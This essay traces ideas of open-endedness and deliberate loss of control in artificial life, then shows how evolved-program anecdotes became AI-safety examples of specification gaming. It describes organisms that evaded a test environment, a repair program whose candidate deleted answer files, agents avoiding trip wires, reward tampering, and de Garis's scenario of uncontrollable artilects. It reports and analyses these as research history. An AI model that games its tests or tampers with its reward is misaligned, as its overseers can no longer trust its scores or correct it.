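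The observer studies the first t artefacts and then predicts a later one, number T. A loss function measures how bad the prediction is. Writing E for the average over chance, the two conditions are:

```
novelty:       for every t and every T > t,
               there is a T' > T with
               E[loss(t, T')] > E[loss(t, T)]

learnability:  for every T and all t < t' < T,
               E[loss(t', T)] < E[loss(t, T)]
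```

Some invented losses make this easier to follow:

| Artefacts studied | Loss on the 20th | Loss on the 30th | Loss on the 40th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

A system is novel if an observer who stops studying its artefacts predicts later ones less and less accurately. For example, an observer who stops after ten artefacts predicts the 20th badly, the 30th worse and the 40th worse still. The system is learnable if studying more artefacts improves the observer's predictions. In this example, studying five more reduces the observer's loss on the 20th artefact from 10 to 5, and on the 40th from 30 to 25. The system is open-ended if both patterns continue without end.

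Random noise fails the test for novelty. Suppose a machine rolls a fair die, and an observer does not know at first that it is fair. The observer's average loss might be 2.8 bits per roll after ten rolls, and after thousands it approaches 2.58 bits, the lowest possible with six equally likely faces. The observer has learned something, but the rolls are not novel, because after any given number of them the expected loss is the same on the next roll as on the millionth.

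Hughes and colleagues give the example of a television showing static, then imagine a remote control that keeps switching it to a new and arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but watching more of the earlier channels doesn't reduce the viewer's error in predicting a later one, so the system isn't learnable.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer, who must find what it produces both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student finds the designs novel and can learn from them, but a mouse can't learn from them, and an alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. Similarly, a program that teaches itself the board game Go never produces strategies that are novel to an oracle that knows perfect play. An average player eventually can't learn from the strategies,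 though a strong professional may be able to keep learning for longer.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer's memory and the time span considered. Somebody who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order will keep meeting new ideas that earlier articles help to explain, until they start forgetting those articles. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be open-ended for a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variations but showed little that was new after about a month of training.

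They argued that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended to an observer who could model their training data, because a fixed body of text eventually stops surprising such an observer. They conceded that regular retraining and the new material people put into prompts weaken this argument.

### A coin that passes the test

The definition has the awkward consequence that a counter driven by coin tosses is open-ended. The counter starts at zero, and for each new artefact a fair coin toss adds one for heads or subtracts one for tails. The best prediction of any later value is the last value seen. With squared error as the loss, the expected loss on artefact T after seeing t artefacts is exactly T − t, which gives every number in the table above. Both inequalities therefore hold for ever.

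One of two possible answers from Hughes and colleagues, which they suggest for practical use, is to subtract an estimate of the irreducible randomness from the loss. The counter's whole loss comes from tosses that haven't happened yet, so the subtraction would leave nothing and the counter would not meet the novelty condition. But the subtraction might remove too much. One of their examples of open-endedness is POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them, and they attribute its novelty to mutation, which is partly random.

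They could also reply that nobody cares about the counter. On their account, the observer's choice of loss function determines what is interesting, and a sensible observer would choose to predict something else. That seems right, but it leaves the observer to decide what to predict, which is the hardest part of the problem, much as novelty search leaves the experimenter to decide how to describe behaviour.

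Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that a fixed evaluator often cannot judge the full value of a new concept, because some of that value appears only in problems that people can't state without the concept. Entropy is one of their examples. They say a good new concept must shorten the solutions to many problems by more, in total, than the length of its own definition, and must also bring some new problems within reach. Suppose a concept takes 30 bits to define and shortens the solutions to ten problems by 5 bits each. It saves 20 bits overall, but an evaluator who knows of only three of those problems will count just 15 bits of savings against the 30-bit definition and reject it.

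The argument bears on Hughes and colleagues' definition, which requires the observer to fix the loss function in advance, without knowing the system. This rule prevents an observer from ignoring the system's output, thinking up something interesting and giving the system the credit. But an observer who had chosen a loss function before anyone had the concept of entropy might have seen little of value in the work that introduced it. Cao and Yang want evaluators that change along with the concepts they evaluate, and such evaluators would need another safeguard against crediting a system with the observer's ideas.

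Hughes and colleagues describe their learnability condition as rather strict, because the expected loss must fall with every additional artefact. They suggest a weaker version in which the loss only has to be likely to fall. They also offer a version based on compression, in which later artefacts take more bits to describe, but studying more of the history reduces the bits needed for any one of them. Both versions still require deciding what the observer should care about.

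### What the observer has to be able to do

The four definitions give different verdicts on the middle column of Rule 30, the simple automaton whose output looks random:

| Definition | What it requires | Rule 30's middle column |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence test | Surprise in an observer who knows the design | Passes, at least for Wolfram |
| Weak emergence | No way to derive the result except simulation | Passes, as far as anyone knows |
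| Activity statistics | Components that outlast those in a neutral run | Does not apply, as nothing reproduces |
| Novelty and learnability | Losses that rise with distance and fall with study | Fails |

Rule 30 does not meet the newest definition for any likely observer. An observer who treats the column as a series of coin tosses has a loss of one bit on each cell, however many cells came before it. An observer who works out the rule can calculate every cell and has zero loss. The loss does not rise along a row in either case.

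Under these definitions and measures from the 1990s, a system could succeed without anyone learning anything from it. Ray's criteria for synthetic life did not require that a person be able to understand it. Calculating the activity statistics required counting genotypes, but not understanding how they worked. In the emergence test, a gap in the observer's understanding counted in a system's favor, and the gap never had to close.

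Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, require an observer who gets better at predicting the system by studying its output. If the artefacts become too strange for people to learn from, the system stops being open-ended to people, however remarkable its output. Some artificial-life researchers would have counted a system that nobody could make sense of as a success, but it does not meet this definition. The condition does not ensure control, because an observer can get better at predicting a system without gaining any power to change what it does. Some safety researchers regard the definition itself as a description of something unsafe.

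Hughes and colleagues also allow non-human observers, such as a language model that judges what is novel and learnable, or even the system itself. Such an observer might have a much larger memory than any person, and could keep finding the output learnable long after people can no longer follow it. For that reason, they say that human observers must take priority where safety is concerned. The inequalities apply to every observer equally, so whoever uses them has to choose to put human observers first.

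## Whether loss of control was itself the aim

Ray expanded his reserve but kept it closed, and Lehman and Stanley stopped pursuing their objective directly as a way of reaching it. All three gave up some control to get something else. Two writers who built no such systems made a bolder claim. Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, treated a technology's escape from control as a measure of its power. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took Kelly literally and concluded that engineers now lose control on purpose.

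### Kelly's law

Kelly put the idea most bluntly at Stanford in 2000, in a debate on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned of machines that copy themselves and go out of human control. In *Spiritual Robots* (2000), the transcript of Kelly's talk, he replies that such machines are like children. Parents train a child knowing that they will have to let go, and refusing to do so would be cruel because the child could never reach its full potential. Kelly thought people should worry about the new machines, as parents of teenagers worry a little, because he saw the worry as confirming the technology's power. He then stated as a law that the power of technology is "proportional to its inherent 'out-of-controlness'", and added that a technology nobody can worry about is "not revolutionary enough".

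Dupuy quotes a longer version, in which Kelly also links a technology's power to its "inherent ability to surprise and be generative". Those words are not in the transcript, where Kelly links power only to escaping control. Dupuy's note gives the title of the debate but cites *The Technium*, which Kelly was writing online, so the extra words may come from a later written version.

The only evidence Kelly gave for the law was the comparison with children, and exceptions are easy to find. Nuclear weapons, for example, are extremely powerful, but the governments that own them want them to go off only on command. Where the law does seem to hold, power may cause the loss of control rather than result from it. Millions of people found uses for printing that its inventors never imagined, and this power made it hard to control, but taking away a printer's control of the press would not have made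 it more powerful.

### How Dupuy gets from surprise to dispossession

Dupuy makes his argument in *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, an essay on the website Metanexus. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener named after the Greek word for a steersman. The philosopher Martin Heidegger saw it as the height of humanity's ambition to master the world. Dupuy thinks Heidegger noticed only the half that Wiener stood for, control and design. The mathematician John von Neumann stood for the other half, complexity and self-organisation, in which order arises from a system's parts without anyone arranging it. The cyberneticians wanted to design a machine that would organise itself, and Dupuy argues that they never resolved this contradiction.

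Dupuy finds the same contradiction in nanotechnology, whose enthusiasts hoped to replace the blind tinkering of evolution with deliberate design. Some of them also wanted to build self-organising systems, which he equates with life. The essential property of life is its ability to make radically new things, so anyone who wants to create life must try to reproduce that ability. Engineers with this aim succeed only to the extent that their creations can surprise them.

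Dupuy then cites Hannah Arendt, who wrote in 1958 that scientists had gone from observing nature to starting natural processes that would never have happened without them, including some "processes of no return". The sorcerer's apprentice loses control by mistake, but Dupuy concludes that people will lose control of their creations "by design", and that "design" now means "non-mastery and out-of-controlness".

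The early steps of the argument are sound. Nobody can specify in advance something that is supposed to be radically new, and Ray made much the same point about breeding corn from algae. But a maker can be surprised by a creation and still be able to switch it off. Arendt's irreversible processes would connect surprise to loss of control for something released into nature, such as a microbe that multiplies in soil, but not for a program running inside a simulated computer.

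The evidence about what engineers want is also thin. The only person Dupuy quotes in support of surprise as a test of success is Kelly, whom he calls an applied physicist, though Kelly opened his talk by saying he was neither a scientist nor a technologist. Other evidence in the essay points the other way. Dupuy quotes the credo of a US National Science Foundation report on merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, which ends by saying that the computing people can "monitor and control" the result. He also describes synthetic biologists who met in Greenland in 2007, warned of the dangers of their work and set rules for themselves.

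Dupuy expects such rules to fail. Biotechnologists drew up a charter at Asilomar in 1975, and he says it collapsed within a few years under pressure from technological progress and commercial greed. If he is right, people may well lose control of what they make, but competition would explain the loss even if nobody had wanted it.

He says he is looking for the assumptions beneath a research programme, which usually stay hidden, so he could reply that researchers might serve a goal they would sincerely deny having. That reply would protect the thesis from quotations in which engineers ask for control, but it would also make Kelly's remark much less useful as support.

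### What Kelly asked for

The chapter on the future of control in Kelly's earlier book, *Out of Control* (1994), is much milder than the book's title. It opens with an invented story in which three computer artists turn Mickey Mouse into a simulated actor in 2001. He can play a scene from a brief instruction, and they later give him the ability to learn. By 2007 his timing is superb, but he has a terrible temper, resents Donald Duck, and balks at walking off a cliff because he has learned to avoid edges. The programmers can't remove these habits without damaging skills they want to keep, so the directors put up with him.

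Kelly writes that control is a spectrum from total domination to none, and that "out of control" is "a great exaggeration" of the state he expects lifelike machines to reach. He expects them to remain "indirectly under our influence and guidance". He considers calling this relationship shepherding, but decides that "manage" comes closest. Even that word might imply too much control, since people manage the Everglades with little say in what happens among the snakes and marsh grass.

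Later in the chapter, Kelly writes that artificial behaviour has to be "supervised or controlled" to be useful to people. He describes Oz, a simulated world that Joseph Bates was building at Carnegie Mellon University, where a visitor could take part in a story without wrecking the plot. One of the research questions was how to make creatures with "autonomy, but not too much". Pattie Maes of MIT was willing to give up more control. She wanted her creatures to learn with little supervision and develop their own goals, though they were only cartoon hamsters in an on-screen pen, which begged for food and ran from a fast-moving hand.

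On his website, Kelly summarizes this theme of the book by saying that people will have to give organic machines "guidelines and self-governance" and relinquish "some of our total control". In *Still Out of Control* (2021), a retrospective updated in 2026, he calls the title his biggest regret and says the book was about "a new kind of para-control". This account agrees with what he printed in 1994. Without that agreement, it would be weak evidence of what he meant, because he gave it years later and had come to dislike how the title sounded.

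Kelly went further in the Stanford talk than in the book. He still wanted to train technology to be "a good citizen", but he expected that people would sometimes be unable to control it. He was calm about this because he thought that new species usually fit in among the old ones and very rarely replace them. That is little comfort, because a single exception can do great harm. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. The comparison with children has a similar weakness, because a grown child who turns out badly still has to deal with neighbours and police who are at least as strong, while a machine that copies itself might not.

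### A practitioner's complaint

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell directed the Adaptive Computation Program at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. When Mitchell (1995) reviewed Kelly's *Out of Control* for *Technology Review*, she enjoyed its stories, including one about 5,000 computer-graphics experts who jointly flew a simulator by voting on each move, but she disliked its philosophy. Kelly had written that networks convey "a power beyond understanding". Mitchell put this more plainly, saying that networks have many connected parts and that their behaviour is generally hard to analyse mathematically.

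Mitchell shared Kelly's wonder at insect colonies and brains, and believed that methods inspired by biology were the future of computing. But she thought his musings left out the goal of science, which is to understand the mechanisms. She also worried about an "almost religious faith in evolution" as the saviour of artificial intelligence. Early promises of thinking machines had led to disappointment, and she feared that inflated hopes for evolution would hold back real progress. She considered the work unfinished if nobody could explain the resulting behaviour. Her complaint was more about understanding than control, but someone who wants to know how a system works is unlikely to value it for being impossible to understand.

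### What anthropologists saw

Some of Mitchell's colleagues held stranger beliefs. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich studied artificial-life researchers, mainly at Santa Fe, in the early 1990s and described them in *Silicon Second Nature* (1998). According to his publisher, University of California Press, they viewed self-replicating programs, even computer viruses, as new forms of life. Publishers Weekly reports that many believed their programs were actual life-forms, mutating and behaving unpredictably in an alternative universe.

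People with this belief have a reason to want unpredictability, since a creature whose every move its maker can predict seems more like a machine than an animal. But the alternative universe also confined the programs, as Ray's simulated computer did.

Helmreich argued that artificial life researchers' own ideas about gender, kinship, race and economics shaped the worlds they built, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists who need to get ALife*. If so, they had more influence over their creations than they realised. They might build an assumption into a simulated world and then mistake the result for a discovery about nature.

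A reader's review on a University of York website, *Silicon Second Nature* (2001), objects to the claim that such biases pollute everything the researchers did. A researcher's ideas about family may well explain why they call one program the "parent" of another, but those ideas need not affect which program gets copied.

### Creatures that their makers cannot master

Langton wanted to find the general principles of life, but many European researchers were more interested in thinking. Lars Christian Risan (1997), an anthropologist who spent eight months of 1994 with the artificial-life group at the University of Sussex, describes researchers who held that a creature's cognition depends on its body and its surroundings. Someone who builds robots to study thinking in this way wants them to cope with situations that nobody has specified for them.

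In June 1995 the philosopher Isabelle Stengers gave her view of the field's aims at a European artificial-life meeting in Granada. The published version of her talk, *God's Heart and the Stuff of Life* (2000), contains the sentence that best supports Dupuy: "They want to be creators of artificial entities that they cannot master."

Stengers contrasts such entities with ordinary experiments, where success looks like obedience. Galileo's polished balls rolled down a slope as his theory predicted, and so they counted as evidence for it. An artificial creature was supposed to select for itself what to take into account, and to respond in a way its maker could not have deduced. Unpredictability alone would not be enough, because chaotic systems have that too. The response also had to make sense, though only after the event. The maker therefore could not master the creature in the sense of working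 out its responses beforehand. Stengers mentions Frankenstein's monster and the robots of *Terminator*, but says that rebellion may not be the most relevant myth for these researchers.

She prefers Wagner's myth. The god Wotan needs a hero to recover a magic ring, and nobody must be able to say that the hero was acting on Wotan's orders. He thinks he has found one in Siegmund, who has apparently acquired a sword by himself. Wotan's wife, Fricka, points out that Wotan arranged for him to find it. Anyone who builds an artificial creature faces the same objection. The builder wrote the rules the creature follows, so a critic can always say it only seems to act for itself.

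This objection gives builders a motive to play down their own role. Stengers noticed that many articles stressed what an artefact did "on its own", with little or no mention of how its designer had guided it. A historian who relied on those articles would tend to overestimate how much control the researchers had given up.

Stengers wanted the researchers to be open about the guidance. She compared them to adults who treat a baby as if it had thrown its spoon for a reason. The adults are mistaken, but treating the baby this way helps it become a person who does things for reasons. She was suggesting what the field could become and did not survey its members, so her sentence about mastery is an interpretation of what they wanted. Her remark about the missing guidance is easier to check against the published articles.

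### Robots with nobody at the controls

The most famous use of the phrase is in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989), in which two MIT roboticists proposed exploring other planets with swarms of robots weighing one or two kilograms each. "Out of control" meant that operators on Earth would not control the robots, and had little to do with surprise. Signals between planets are so slow that an operator's correction can arrive minutes or hours late, whereas a robot that senses a rock with its own leg can react at once. Doing without operators would also save the weight and cost of most communications equipment, and simpler machines break down less.

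Their model was Genghis, a six-legged robot that took 12 weeks to build. Its program consists of 57 small units, each of which moves between a few states in response to sensors and timers. Forty-eight of them are six copies of the same eight units, one copy per leg. When a raised leg swings forward, the other five push back a little, which moves the body along, and then the raised leg lowers itself. Only five of the 57 units have a central role, and two of those coordinate the walking by determining which leg lifts next. If a leg hits an obstacle such as a book, a further layer of behaviour overrides the basic one until the robot is on flat ground again.

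Brooks and Flynn wrote these behaviours by hand and gave the robots specific jobs. About a hundred of them might spend months or years piling up lunar soil, which would later shield astronauts from radiation. Much smaller robots, which they called gnats, might hop around Mars looking for a particular chemical. A gnat that found it would anchor itself and raise a tiny reflector for a spacecraft to spot from orbit.

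The gnat robots would be too small for two-way communication, so nobody could have told them to stop. Brooks and Flynn deliberately accepted this lack of containment, giving reliability as their reason. They could accept it because the robots would be on another planet, could not reproduce and would eventually wear out.

### Machines defined as beyond control

Hugo de Garis, who led a brain-building group at the ATR research laboratories in Kyoto, wrote about machines that would be uncontained on Earth. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) uses the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine far more intelligent than any person and able to redesign itself. De Garis accepted that people would also build obedient intelligent machines, but he did not count those as artilects, because an artilect "by definition, is beyond our control".

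De Garis argued that an artilect could improve itself by trying out changes to its parts and keeping those that a higher part judged to work. Eventually it would try to change the highest part, and nothing would be left to judge the result. Living things face the same problem, and their test is survival. De Garis thought artilects might have no other test either. Humans would not be intelligent enough to understand the changes, so they could never be sure that a friendly machine would stay friendly. If materials ran short, it might decide to remove the inferior species that used the most.

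He expected people to divide into "Cosmists", who would want to let artilects evolve as they wished, and "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who would want to prevent it. He considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines, but noted that the artilects might come back.

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis argues that engineers would have to evolve artilects, because a brain with a quadrillion connections is too complicated to design. He writes that their behaviour would be "so complex as to be unpredictable, and therefore potentially threatening". Unpredictability alone is not a threat, since the cellular automaton Rule 30 is unpredictable but harmless. De Garis's case depends more on his assumptions that artilects would be far more capable than people and able to rewrite their own motives.

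He called himself "highly ambivalent" about building them and predicted that a war over whether to do so would kill billions of people. He was also directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved neural-network modules, and cited it as an example of how technologists were creating the problem.

De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might decide to wipe it out. The votes usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. People who go to such a lecture are not typical, and raising a hand commits no one to anything. But many of them were apparently willing to risk the most serious kind of loss of control.

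### Which kind of control they would give up

A person who wanted to lose control for its own sake would have an unusual preference. Offered two systems that were equally inventive and useful, they would choose the one that nobody could stop. None of these writers expresses that preference, although they wanted or accepted quite different things:

| | Unpredictable | Undirected | Uncontained |
|---|---|---|---|
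| Kelly | Welcomed it | In part, with people still guiding | Expected it at times, after training |
| The researchers Stengers addressed | Wanted it, if the behaviour made sense | In part, with guidance they played down | Not among the aims she describes |
| Brooks and Flynn | Accepted it in the details | No, the robots had set jobs | Accepted it on other planets |
| De Garis | Expected it | Expected it once artilects redesigned themselves | Feared it, and worked on artificial brains anyway |

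Many researchers wanted unpredictable systems, and several were willing to give up some direction over them. Far fewer would give up containment, and those who would had reasons other than losing control for its own sake. Brooks and Flynn wanted robots that worked when help was hours away. Kelly thought that machines, like children, could reach their full power only if people let them go. The Cosmists in de Garis's forecast come closest to wanting uncontained machines, since they would let artilects evolve freely, but he imagined them doing so because they thought they were building gods.

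## How evolved surprises became examples of failure

Most of the surprises that evolved programs produced were small and rather silly, and they rarely gave researchers reason to think about godlike machines. In one case a creature fell over when it should have walked, and in another a program passed its tests after a related program deleted the answers. Researchers told these stories as comic relief in talks and seldom published them. People working on AI safety later used similar stories as evidence that a machine may do what earns a high score even when nobody wants that behavior.

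### Collecting the stories

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known collection of evolved surprises. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, including Thomas Ray, Karl Sims and Kenneth Stanley.

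They wanted a written record because scientific papers usually leave such stories out. A researcher who finds that a population has exploited a bug will fix the bug, rerun the experiment and report only the second run. They also wanted to answer biologists who dismissed digital evolution as only a simulation. They argued that a model does not simply reflect its maker's wishes if its results keep contradicting the maker's expectations. Early artificial-life researchers had valued surprise for much the same reason.

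The paper sorts the anecdotes into four groups. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher intended. In the second, the population exploited a bug in the software or hardware. The third contains legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. For example, one team used MAP-Elites to find fast gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty, but the program filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The fourth group contains results that resemble something in nature, such as Tierra's parasites.

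The anecdotes appear under 27 headings, and only 11 of those belong to the first two groups. Still, Lehman and colleagues thought that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for was probably the most common surprise in the field. Readers can't confirm this from the collection, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and printed what they called the "greatest hits", and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. They suggested surveying practitioners to find out how common surprise is.

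### Towers that fell over

In the early 1990s Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small networks that controlled the forces at their joints. To get creatures that could walk, he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid, and toppled over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

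The score favoured tall creatures because falling over moved their centre of mass sideways. If a thin tower with its centre of mass five metres up topples without slipping, its centre of mass ends up about five metres to one side. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of about half a metre per second. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much, and falling takes no muscles or coordination. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature collapse before the measurement began.

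His swimmers exploited the simulation itself. It first used the Euler method, which calculates the forces at the start of each short time step and treats the motion as steady until the next one. The resulting error is small for slow movements but grows quickly for fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the method multiplies the energy at every step by

```
1 + (w × h)²
```

where h is the length of the step and w measures how fast the weight oscillates. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight with w = 1 gains about 1 per cent in energy over a simulated second. At ten times that rate of oscillation, its energy grows to 2.7 times what it was. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but some of them similarly gained energy by twitching small body parts very quickly, and shot through the water at impossible speeds.

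Sims treated these surprises as comedy, and *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) includes "Bloopers", outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating. He expected evolving creatures to find any bug that leaked energy, and considered this an amusing, though not necessarily practical, way to debug a simulation.

Fixing a score doesn't always work the first time. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then scored them instead by how far the block that started nearest the ground rose above it. Scores improved nearly tenfold in some cases, and when he looked at the creatures to find out why, he saw long poles with heavy heads. Each one kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

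### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a real chip that software could rewire. The circuit's task, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Evolution could use 100 logic cells in a corner of the chip, but no clock. Each cell responds within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, so many people thought the task impossible.

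Each candidate heard five bursts of each tone, in random order. A device added up the circuit's output voltage over each half-second burst, and the program calculated

```
fitness = | k1 × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings)
          - k2 × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) | / 10
```

A circuit scored well if its output was high for one tone and low for the other, whichever way round. Thompson adjusted the scoring constants k1 and k2, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that just passed its input through would score zero. Without the adjustment, tiny measurement differences rewarded these useless circuits, and the population got stuck on them.

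The best circuit's output looked perfect after about 4,100 generations. Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he held them constant. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The score allowed this because it measured only the output voltage. Human designers treat the cells as on-off switches and let them interact only through the wiring, because otherwise they could not work out what a circuit would do. Thompson left those restrictions out because he wanted evolution to use whatever the silicon could physically do. He was hoping for this kind of result, though he could not have predicted the details.

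Lehman and colleagues put the circuit among the valid solutions, but they also write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. This overstates the sensitivity to temperature that Thompson measured. The story had evidently been exaggerated in retelling, even though their collection was meant to prevent that. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output was wrong for a small fraction of the time. Moving the best circuit to another part of the chip reduced its fitness by about 7 per cent, and another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there.

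Thompson saw the dependence on local conditions as the outstanding problem with his method. He planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

### Organisms that failed to replicate under test

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms that, like Ray's, were self-copying programs. Those that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and therefore replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, and increases in their speed would have complicated this. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

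Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. They didn't need any notion of a test or a wish to deceive, because the system deleted fast mutants unless they stopped replicating on the test inputs.

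Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones. Replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow during its test. If it passed, it could then benefit from the task in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

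Sims could see his creatures fall over, but Ofria's measurements showed no problem. A test that rejects some behaviour also selects for whatever hides that behaviour from the test. This matters beyond evolution, to anyone who repeatedly adjusts a system until it passes the test.

### From anecdote to warning

Two years before the anthology came out, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had used an evolved circuit as a warning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were machine-learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley who wanted to discuss accidents without relying on scenarios about superintelligence. One of their five problems was "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming. They imagined an office-cleaning robot that shuts its eyes because it is rewarded when it sees no mess.

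Their evolved example was a circuit that was supposed to be an oscillator but became a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby PC. This experiment was separate from Thompson's tone detector and is a clearer case of gaming. Someone who asks for an oscillator wants a circuit that produces its own rhythm, and this one would presumably have lost its rhythm if the PC had been switched off.

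Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking may be a deep and general problem because it appears in so many fields. The range of cases supports the claim that it is general, since careless individual programmers can hardly explain all of them. They expected the problem to become more common as systems grow more complex, because a more complicated system has more bugs and an agent with more options has more ways to reach them. They also conceded that developers could often correct it without much harm in the simple systems of 2016.

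"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested "trip wires" as one possible remedy for reward hacking. These are deliberate weaknesses that an agent should leave alone and that raise an alarm if it uses them. The paper warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize a trip wire and avoid it. Ofria's organisms suggest that this doesn't take much capability. Very simple programs got past his test because he ran it on so many of them and bred from those that passed.

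In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, merged several people's collections into one public list. Her announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, named evolutionary algorithms gaming the fitness function as one of the main types of example, and offered the list as a resource for AI safety. Krakovna came to see the list as an outreach tool, and thought such tools have more impact when they are fun.

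A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the latest from 2021. About 25 of them, depending on a few borderline cases, come from evolutionary computation or artificial life. Fourteen cite the 2018 anthology, and three more describe cases that the anthology also covers. Of these 17, all but Thompson's circuit come from the anthology's first two groups. The list rightly omits the elbow-walking robot and Tierra's parasites, which are not examples of gaming. But someone who knew the field only through the list would think that evolved programs surprise people mainly by cheating.

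### The case of the deleted files

Both collections include a story about GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In one experiment, a scoring program compared each candidate's output with the correct output, stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues write that many perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations, although the programs were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, so the scoring program had nothing to compare against and gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers.

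The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* says that GenProg "learns to delete the target output files" and has the repaired program output nothing. That makes deletion sound like a strategy that evolved because it gave an advantage. In the anthology's version, deletion gave the program responsible little or no advantage over its peers, since they got full marks too, so selection would not have particularly favoured it. It looks more like a lucky accident that broke the scoring for every program. The list's version is shorter and easier to connect with modern AI, but it omits the detail that explains what happened.

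The meaning of Thompson's circuit changed even more. The list's entry mentions a logic gate that the circuit needed even though the gate was not connected to the rest, and counts this as "exploiting peculiarities of the hardware". But specification gaming requires missing the intended outcome, and Thompson got the tone detector he intended. The circuit counts as a failure only if it is also required to work on other chips and in other weather. An engineer who wanted to sell it would add that requirement, as Thompson planned to. Even then, the failure would fit better under a different problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that of systems facing conditions unlike those they were trained in.

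### Whose success?

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain how one behaviour can be both a success and a failure. Their example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the block upside down instead of stacking it. Someone testing a learning algorithm can take this as "a good sign", because the algorithm found a new way to do exactly what the reward specified, but it is a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked.

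The anthology's definition of creativity does not settle the question either. Lehman and colleagues call something creative if it is original and effective, but a toppling tower is effective only as measured by the score. Krakovna and colleagues place flipped blocks at one end of a spectrum and AlphaGo's Move 37 at the other, and admit that they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of surprise. One has to ask the designer, who may not have known what was missing from the specification until the system's behavior revealed it.

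When a virtual creature exploits faulty physics, its programmer can fix the physics and tell the story as an amusing anecdote. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases are relevant to the real world, even though its physics has no bugs. The underlying fault, they say, is the designer's mistaken assumption, and people make mistaken assumptions about the world too. For example, the designer of a system that directs traffic might wrongly assume that the roads' control software has no security holes.

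An agent acting in the world might be able to change its own score, because the score has to be stored somewhere, whether in a computer's memory or a person's head. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering, and say that it can't happen to an agent confined to a simulation. GenProg, which was not fully confined, had already shown how easily it can happen. Its candidates could delete files, and the researchers had left the answers where a candidate could reach them, though the damage was limited to the scores.

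The people telling the stories also had different readers in mind. Sims was entertaining people who liked computer animation. The anthology was partly meant to persuade biologists to take digital evolution seriously, and a population that evolved a way around its designer's intentions supported that case. Safety researchers were writing for people who might one day give such systems important work.

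But the two readings were never entirely separate. Lehman and colleagues linked their examples to reward hacking and called for careful supervision of evolved systems in safety-critical uses. They advised researchers to watch simulated solutions as well as read the scores, and to examine each design decision as an adversary would. They also suggested that digital evolution could improve people's intuitions about incentives before they designed rewards for AI. They wrote that practitioners improve at this with experience, but that even experienced ones get comical results when they start on a new simulation.

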